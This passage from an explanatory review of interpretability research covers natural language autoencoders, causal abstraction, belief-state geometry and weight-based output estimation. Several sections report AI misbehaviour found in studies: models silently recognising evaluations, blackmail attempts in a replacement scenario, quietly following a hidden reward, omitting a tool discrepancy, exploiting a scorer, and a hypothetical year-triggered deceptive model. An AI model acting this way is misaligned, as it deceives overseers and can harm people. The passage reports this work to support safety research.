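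1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the mean and 1 for a perfect one.

This objective does not require readable text. The two models could develop a private code, and without prior training on a similar task, some runs produced gibberish that still improved the reconstruction. The researchers therefore began with a simpler task. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one, then trained both models on pairs of descriptions and activations. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after this stage and 60–80% after the main training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the explanations also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

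To test whether the verbalizer encoded information in its exact wording, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. If it had, these changes should have made the reconstructor do much worse, but it did only slightly worse.

NLAs helped Anthropic check Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue such as the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. It is hard to see what they could have asked an oracle to get the same lead.

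### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model check the explanations for references to a test. They counted the model as aware in a response if at least one explanation contained such a reference.

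The website Noqta (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 showed signs of unspoken awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, on 16% of tasks in a test of destructive actions during coding, and in under 1% of real conversations. The method also flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions at Anthropic, both about designing tests, and the researchers treat this 4% as a rough estimate of the error rate. The rate of these signs exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

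These figures depend on the number of tokens sampled, so they are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested. A model can also recognise a format without changing its behaviour. Some of the SWE-bench explanations mentioned only that the task had the benchmark's format.

In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The model often wrote that this looked like a test, and it did so in more responses than the NLA flagged. Checking only fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. However, explanations of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test either, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

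The Jacobian lens provides separate evidence of unspoken awareness. On a similar blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Removing the directions for such words cut the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. As with the steering of Sonnet 4.5 on other tests, the model still behaved well in most responses. Nanda points out that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", which would have changed the rest of its reasoning. If so, the blackmail shows that the written reasoning affected the model's behavior, but does not necessarily show that unspoken recognition of the test did.

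### Whether the text describes the activation

An explainer model can infer a lot about a text from one activation, then use what it learned in its own training to guess what any model would be computing at that point. For example, a model may have wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Given that model's activation from "The capital of Australia is", an explainer that has learned the correct answer could write that the model is about to say "Canberra", because it inferred the question from the activation but took the answer from its own training.

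Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made this objection in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). Privileged information is information about the model's inner workings that its input alone would not provide. They found that a system could do well on the usual benchmarks for explainers without access to the model's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the explainer rather than in the model it was describing.

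The objection matters least for the Jacobian lens, which has no explainer. Its matrix is the same for every prompt and can't supply a fact such as the name of a capital city. The lens can still return irrelevant words, and a researcher may read too much into them. The objection matters most for activation oracles, because the explainer has its own knowledge and also receives a question that hints at the answer. An NLA's verbalizer gets no hint, but it is a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

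A good reconstruction does not prove that the explanation describes what the activation represents. The reconstructor is a copy of the early and middle layers of the model under study, so if an explanation quoted the original text, the reconstructor could produce much the same activation by processing the quotation. The verbalizer does sometimes quote the text, but many texts are too long to quote in full because explanations are limited to about 500 tokens.

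NLAs invent details. One explanation of an activation from a text about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle that the text did not name. The researchers checked such claims against the original texts and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor relies more on the true ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. All these checks concern what the text contained, so nobody can use them to check a claim about what the model suspected.

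The evidence on evaluation awareness has a similar weakness. Opus 4.6 appeared more aware on tests than in real conversations, and rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measure. But both comparisons involve different texts, so an explainer that relied only on the text would produce the same pattern. In a more informative third experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. The measure rose and fell accordingly, even on tests where the model never mentioned being tested. This shows that the explanations respond to the activations and not only to the prompt, though not that they were right about the unsteered model.

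Editing an explanation gives another kind of evidence. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to pick an odd number, but added a line to the system prompt offering a reward for even numbers. The model usually picked an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation that referred to the reward, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results as a steering vector, which made the model pick odd numbers much more often than a random vector did. The edit did not mention any particular number, so the vector probably affected how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

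NLAs have also helped agents that audit models for hidden goals, including a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The verbalizer for that model started as a copy of it, so information about the flaws could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. A verbalizer for a later layer also started as a copy, but its descriptions did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activation contributed too.

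The explanations are most convincing where a different method confirmed them. The malformed training data confirmed the one about Russian. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then tested this with circuit analysis. An attribution graph showed features for "ends in 91" on the original problem, and these influenced the answer more than the features for the tool's result.

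Such checks, like NLAs themselves, are practical only for a few passages. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, not counting the preparatory stage. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once its matrices are computed. Nanda's team computed them for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using eight processors and four prompts.

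Both methods could miss information that a model can't put into words. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

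## Testing a hypothesised algorithm against the network

The Jacobian lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" before it answered 8, but not how it got from "spider" to 8. A researcher can also start by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task, including its intermediate steps, and then test whether the network goes through the same steps. She doesn't need to know which neurons or attention heads carry them out.

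### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. For GPT-2 small's task with Mary and John, the computation would be giving the name that occurs once, the algorithm would be discarding the repeated name, and the implementation would be the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

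He and colleagues argue that work at each level should constrain work at the others. Knowing what a system does narrows down the algorithms worth considering, and knowing how it is built rules some of them out. For example, a 12-layer transformer is unlikely to carry out an algorithm with 100 sequential steps in a single pass. He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. To study deception, they would first ask what counts as lying for an AI system, then which algorithms could produce it, and then which components are involved.

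Hu and colleagues give another reason to work at the level of algorithms. In earlier circuit studies, the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes even when the components carrying it out changed, so an explanation in terms of particular heads would have needed repeated revision.

### Swapping a variable

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an experiment. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if one can match each of the algorithm's variables to a separate part of the network, so that changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part.

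Suppose a network adds three digits, *a* + *b* + *c*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *c*. A researcher can test this with an *interchange intervention*. She runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation at *L*. Then she runs it on another input, the base, and replaces the activation at *L* with the recorded one. This is patching with an exact prediction of the result. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the swap should change *S* from 3 to 9, and the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

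A single swap can't confirm the hypothesis, because the output would also be 1 + 11 = 12 if *L* held *b* + *c*. With a second source, (4, 5, 9), the two possibilities give different outputs.

| What the network reads from *L* | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |

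The algorithm is a causal abstraction only if the network agrees with it for every pair of inputs, and if the same holds for the location that stores *c*. Real networks rarely pass so strict a test, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, this score is ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. The test is harder when the inputs differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that correctly computes "*p* and *q*" for all four possible inputs. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, so it scores 81.25%.

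The test can also show whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Probes recovered the logical relation between the two sentences' objects (such as "bread" and "book") at nearly every location tested, even after a correction for memorisation. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, so most of the information that the probes found did not affect the answer.

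### Learning where a variable is stored

These early experiments assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dropped this assumption. They illustrate the problem with a network that computes "*p* and *q*" with two neurons. It turns the input (*p*, *q*) through 20° and answers "true" if the two results add up to more than 1.8:

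*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*,  *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing *p* with its value from the source should make the answer true. But if a researcher swaps *h*₁, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays false. Neither neuron stores *p*, but if she first turns the activation back through 20°, its first coordinate is exactly *p*. When she swaps that coordinate and undoes the turn, the sum is 1.88, and the answer is true.

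In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for the variable, and the method computes

**x′** = *R*ᵀ[(1 − **m**) ⊙ *R***x**(base) + **m** ⊙ *R***x**(source)].

*R* is the rotation, **m** is 1 for the variable's coordinates and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The network continues from **x′**, and training keeps the network's weights fixed while adjusting *R* to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

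Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes four objects and outputs whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With a learned rotation, the network matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. The best match using separate groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. A rival algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step stayed near 50%, which is chance.

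Even when a variable scores perfectly, it can be unclear what the matching representation stores. A BERT model scored 100% for a variable that recorded whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". When Geiger and colleagues looked for smaller parts inside that representation, they found it stored little more than the two words, from which the network could work out the relation later. In the network that compared objects, the same check found no objects stored in the representation, so that representation did encode equality.

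### How Alpaca compares prices

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to a general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They also used training to determine how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time, which limits how well any correct algorithm can match it. The researchers tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

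| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | That, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket | The two prices, stored together | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

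Alpaca therefore seems to check the boundaries. The first two algorithms are compatible, because the left-boundary algorithm doesn't specify how the model checks the upper price. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation space. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the score for both boundaries was still 0.71, which suggests that it used the same variables and narrowly missed the answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a rotation learned in one setting worked in another. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the scores only slightly. As a control, they ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights. The search reached 69% at one position, barely more than the 66% from always giving the most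 common answer, and fell to 0% on all the transfer tests.

The search can only test algorithms that somebody has thought of, so a fifth algorithm might fit Alpaca better than the four tested. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) relaxes the assumption that one simple algorithm must account for everything a network does, and combines several algorithms into a more accurate explanation.

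### Matching any network to any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Any reversible map from activations to variables will do, and some networks may store variables in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

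1. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so an activation is enough to identify the input.
2. A complicated enough map can work out the input from the activation, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and write the result in one coordinate. It keeps the remaining information in the other coordinates.
3. After a swap, the reversed map can read the new value and calculate what the algorithm would output.
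4. For every possible output, some activation at that layer makes the network produce it. The reversed map returns such an activation, and the network gives the predicted answer.

Suppose the adding network computes *b* + *c* first and never computes *a* + *b*. The map takes the activation for (1, 2, 3), calculates *S* = *a* + *b* = 3, and stores the result in a coordinate. The researcher replaces this value with 9. The reversed map calculates 9 + 3 = 12 and returns the activation for some input that adds up to 12, such as (4, 5, 3). The network adds these numbers, starting with *b* + *c*, and outputs 12. Every swap succeeds, but the researcher attributes to the network a calculation of *a* + *b* that only the map performed.

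The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions usually hold, at least approximately. In their experiments, they found matches even when the network did not solve the task.

The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a version of the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. When the map was a neural network, models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores from the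 start. A rotation came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

On the task of comparing pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues used rotations and found that the equality variables were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps, which scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of a variable depends on the kind of map. Researchers may miss variables if they allow only simple maps, but they may find variables that the network doesn't have if they allow complicated ones.

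### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

The simplest reply is to keep the map linear, as most researchers already do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This supports starting with linear maps, but it is weak evidence that they miss nothing, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

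Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. One of the more flexible linear maps made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided the tasks are hard enough to expose a false match.

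Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard, because the proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues' Pythia maps scored low on names that had not appeared in training. The maps also failed to fit the rival algorithm that stores the first object, except when there were few enough examples to memorise. A flexible map scored above 99% with 1,000 examples, but never above 55% with 1.28 million, even on the training data.

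How much the new inputs must differ from the old ones is harder to decide. The maps for random networks worked on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar, so they would have passed an ordinary held-out test. Wu and colleagues changed the price range and answer format, which exposed the false match in their random model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds further safeguards, such as requiring each variable to have its own part of the network and changing several variables at once, but reports that these only reduce the problem.

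### Comparing two networks directly

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid fitting a map from an algorithm to a network. They ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what it is. First they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Each of *n* rounds includes one such comparison for each network, and *s* counts how often the variant is closer. The score is

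1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is about 1. If the variant is always closer, *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers they had built to use known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If such results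 hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

This method only partly answers the objection from Sutter and colleagues. It doesn't map the network to an algorithm, so a map can't do the algorithm's computation. But its similarity measure allows only linear transformations between the two sets of activations, so it still depends on an assumption about how networks store information. The method also requires knowing which components are unimportant, and for the language models the researchers took this from published circuits.

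### Where the approach meets circuit discovery

Circuit researchers find the parts first and then have to work out what they do. Testing a hypothesised algorithm starts with the difficult step, which is writing the algorithm. This is hard for a task like predicting the next word of ordinary text, and for some tasks nobody knows how to do it. A successful match also gives less detail than a circuit. Wu and colleagues can say that Alpaca represents whether an amount is above the lower price, and in which layers, but not which attention heads compared the two numbers.

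Circuit analysis and causal abstraction share their main experiment, since an interchange intervention is a form of patching. Geiger and colleagues class circuit explanations as a kind of causal abstraction. For example, the claim that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small signal to later heads which name to avoid is a hypothesis about a variable, and a researcher can test it by swapping that variable's value between sentences. Knowing the circuit also narrows down where to look for the variable, which makes a flexible map less likely to produce a false match. But several circuits and several algorithms can still fit the same network, so agreement between the two approaches does not prove that an explanation is the only correct one.

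## Mathematical theories that predict what a network represents or outputs

A researcher without an algorithm to test can derive a prediction from something already known, such as the process that generated the training data or the network's weights, and then measure whether the network matches it. The prediction might be the shape that the activations form or the average value of an output, and making it doesn't require identifying any of the network's components.

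### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) believe that a general theory of this kind is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. Just as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would explain how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights during training. It would use the architecture, data, objective and learning rule to predict the course of training, the resulting weights and representations, and the network's performance. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe aggregate quantities and average cases.

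One success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Normally the best rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at every size. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks found a way to scale the settings so that the best rate stays almost constant. Engineers can now tune the rate on a small network and use it for a large one, but the theory doesn't describe what either network has learned.

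For that reason, Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Interpretability researchers discover structures such as induction heads, and theorists can then try to explain why training produces them. Theorists could also work out when the assumptions of circuit analysis hold, such as the assumption that features are directions or that a circuit occupies only a few components. Simon and colleagues see singular learning theory, which studies training through the geometry of the loss, as another route to the same goal.

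### Tracking a hidden state

One group of researchers has used this style of reasoning to predict what activations should look like. Suppose a source is permanently in one of two states, which are equally likely at the outset. In state 1 it emits the token A with probability 0.9, and in state 2 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it emits B. Anyone predicting the next token has to keep a running probability for the state, because the state itself is hidden. After one A, Bayes' rule gives state 1 a probability of

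(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The chance that the next token is also A is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.95, while a B would lower it to 0.36. Researchers call this running probability a *belief state*.

In a hidden Markov model, the state can also change between tokens. If the list **η** holds the current probabilities of the states, the update after token *x* is

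**η′** = **η***T*(*x*) / (sum of the entries of **η***T*(*x*)),

where row *i*, column *j* of *T*(*x*) is the probability that a source in state *i* moves to state *j* and emits *x*.

A process called Mess3 has three states and three tokens. In one version, the source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matching its state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. The table gives the ideal beliefs after a few short texts.

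| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves all the points by a fixed rule. The beliefs possible after a text ending in A are therefore a shrunken, distorted copy of all the beliefs possible one token earlier, and the same is true for B and C. The whole pattern is a fractal, made of three smaller copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, and so on. Anyone who knows the process can draw this fractal before training a network.

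### Finding the shape in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. The network received only the tokens. They then fitted a linear map from its final activations, which had 64 numbers each, to the three ideal probabilities. This is much like training a linear probe, but with probabilities as targets. The map's outputs formed the predicted fractal when plotted.

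A map with enough freedom might produce a fractal from any activations, so they ran several checks. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the best-fitting map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

In Mess3, different beliefs go with different predictions for the next token, so the network might have stored only those predictions. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an ideal predictor must still remember the first because it helps determine the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances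 between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). However, the pattern was visible only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers.

The theory explains why the information must be present, but not why a linear map can recover it. Another researcher hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The evidence that trained networks do store them linearly comes from experiments.

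The same reasoning can predict outputs. Simplex (2025), the research group behind much of this work, studied networks trained on tosses from 29 coins with evenly spaced biases and then shown tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct for the fair coin. After one head, it gives more weight to coins biased toward heads and raises the probability to 0.66, which increases its expected loss from 1 bit to about 1.07. A well-trained network should therefore get worse at predicting the fair coin before it gets better, and Simplex observed this in its experiments.

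### How attention approximates the update

A match between activations and beliefs doesn't show how the network computes the beliefs, and Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested this. The question is puzzling because Bayes' rule works through the tokens one at a time, whereas an attention head reads all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, therefore worked out what belief a head could build by adding a separate correction for each token:

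approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given only that token − starting belief).

For Mess3, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for every step back in the text, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In the version above, *x* is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55. After A and then B, the approximate belief is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

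This implies that the head's attention should fall by the same factor with each step back, regardless of which tokens are there, and that the vectors it copies should point towards the corners of the triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a one-layer transformer, apart from a discrepancy in size at the first two positions. The activations formed the approximate pattern after the attention layer and the exact one after the MLP layer.

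Piotrowski and colleagues also predicted when one head would not be enough. If *x* is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections alternate between positive and negative. One head can't supply both, because attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one head predicted such data worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. One head supplied the positive corrections and the other supplied the negative ones. Like a circuit analysis, this explains what two components do and why both are needed, but they started from the data. The explanation is incomplete because they did not derive how the MLP layer turns the approximate pattern into the exact one. Their predictions for attention also became less accurate outside a middle range of settings.

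### From synthetic data to language

Mess3 has three states, but language depends on many hidden variables at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the current sentence. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over them varies in 242 dimensions. If the processes stay independent once the tokens are known, a network can keep a separate belief about each process, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions in total.

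Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five processes of this size. A joint representation would need 135 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in activations, but the trained network needed 11. Networks with room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation gave similar results. They then added noise that linked the processes, so that keeping separate beliefs about each one made predictions worse. The networks still used only about ten dimensions early in training and more later. This makes it more plausible that a language model could track many hidden variables in a residual stream of limited size, although the data were synthetic.

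Nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for ordinary text, because the hidden process behind English can't be written down. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable to text generated by a language model. While Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. The text still looked natural, and a 110-million-parameter transformer learned from it without explicit information about the ring.

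A linear map recovered about half of the variation in the ideal beliefs from this network's activations (R² = 0.49). But a control network trained on text that jumped at random to any of the other seven directions did almost as well on the same documents (0.41). So most of the score comes from recognising the active direction, and only a small part from having learned how the directions follow one another. The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence that the network learned this. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted the network's average activations best, but it did not fit unusually well in the control networks.

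Evidence from models trained on real text is weaker. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a language model's estimates of a mean and a spread lie on curved surfaces in activation space, not along single directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search for belief shapes in Gemma-2-9B without knowing which hidden variables to expect. Levinson looked for groups of autoencoder features whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least some inputs. None of three randomly chosen groups passed this test.

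Only one of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person (I, you or they), also had support from steering. Even for that one, position helped only near the corners of the triangle, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

If language models do represent beliefs this way, it would complicate the work of circuit researchers who rely on sparse autoencoders. Simplex points out that these tools assume features are rarely active and would be at right angles to each other if the network had enough dimensions. Belief states, however, are points in a continuous shape, and the angles between them reflect how similar their predictions are. An autoencoder might split one such shape into many features that look unrelated.

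### Estimating outputs from weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output, such as how often it makes a mistake, without running it on examples. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* made this goal concrete by proposing that such an estimate should beat the usual method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC regards a good enough estimate as an explanation of the network, even if no person could read the calculation behind it.

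Rare failures motivate this work. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then are unlikely to reveal the problem, but a change in circumstances could make the failure common.

ARC's method relies on the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose *u* and *v* are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons compute *X* = *u* + *v* and *Y* = *u* + 2*v*. The average of their product is

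E[*XY*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*).

Presuming independence sets the covariance to zero and gives an estimate of 0 × 0 = 0. But both neurons depend on both inputs, and their weights give a covariance of 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The corrected estimate of 3 is exact and requires no samples. A deep network has too many such relationships to track them all, so the method tracks some and treats the rest as zero.

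Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's expected output one layer at a time. They summarise the activations at each layer with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. They ignore cumulants above some order *K* and take the estimate from the last layer's cumulants.

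For networks with random weights and width *n*, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the computation needed for a squared error of about ε² grows as

*n*²/ε² for sampling, and *n*/ε² for their method.

The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage is smaller in running time because the code is not yet optimised.

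The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated the probability of events that happen roughly once in 570,000 inputs, with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

### AlgZoo and trained networks

Training gives weights a structure that random networks lack and that these calculations don't account for. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because of this structure. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) had already acknowledged that bell curves are too simple to explain everything a network does. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, and think they would need a record of the training to separate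 the two.

ARC released AlgZoo in 2026 to show how hard trained networks are to understand. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each of which performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The 10-parameter network for lists of two numbers is wrong on about one list in 13,000. It applies a different linear rule in each region of the plane of possible inputs, and the boundary between its two answers lies almost exactly on the line where the numbers are equal. The error rate is the share of inputs that fall between the boundary and that line. ARC calculated it with a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, ARC roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries, and its researchers believe they more or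 less understand the network.

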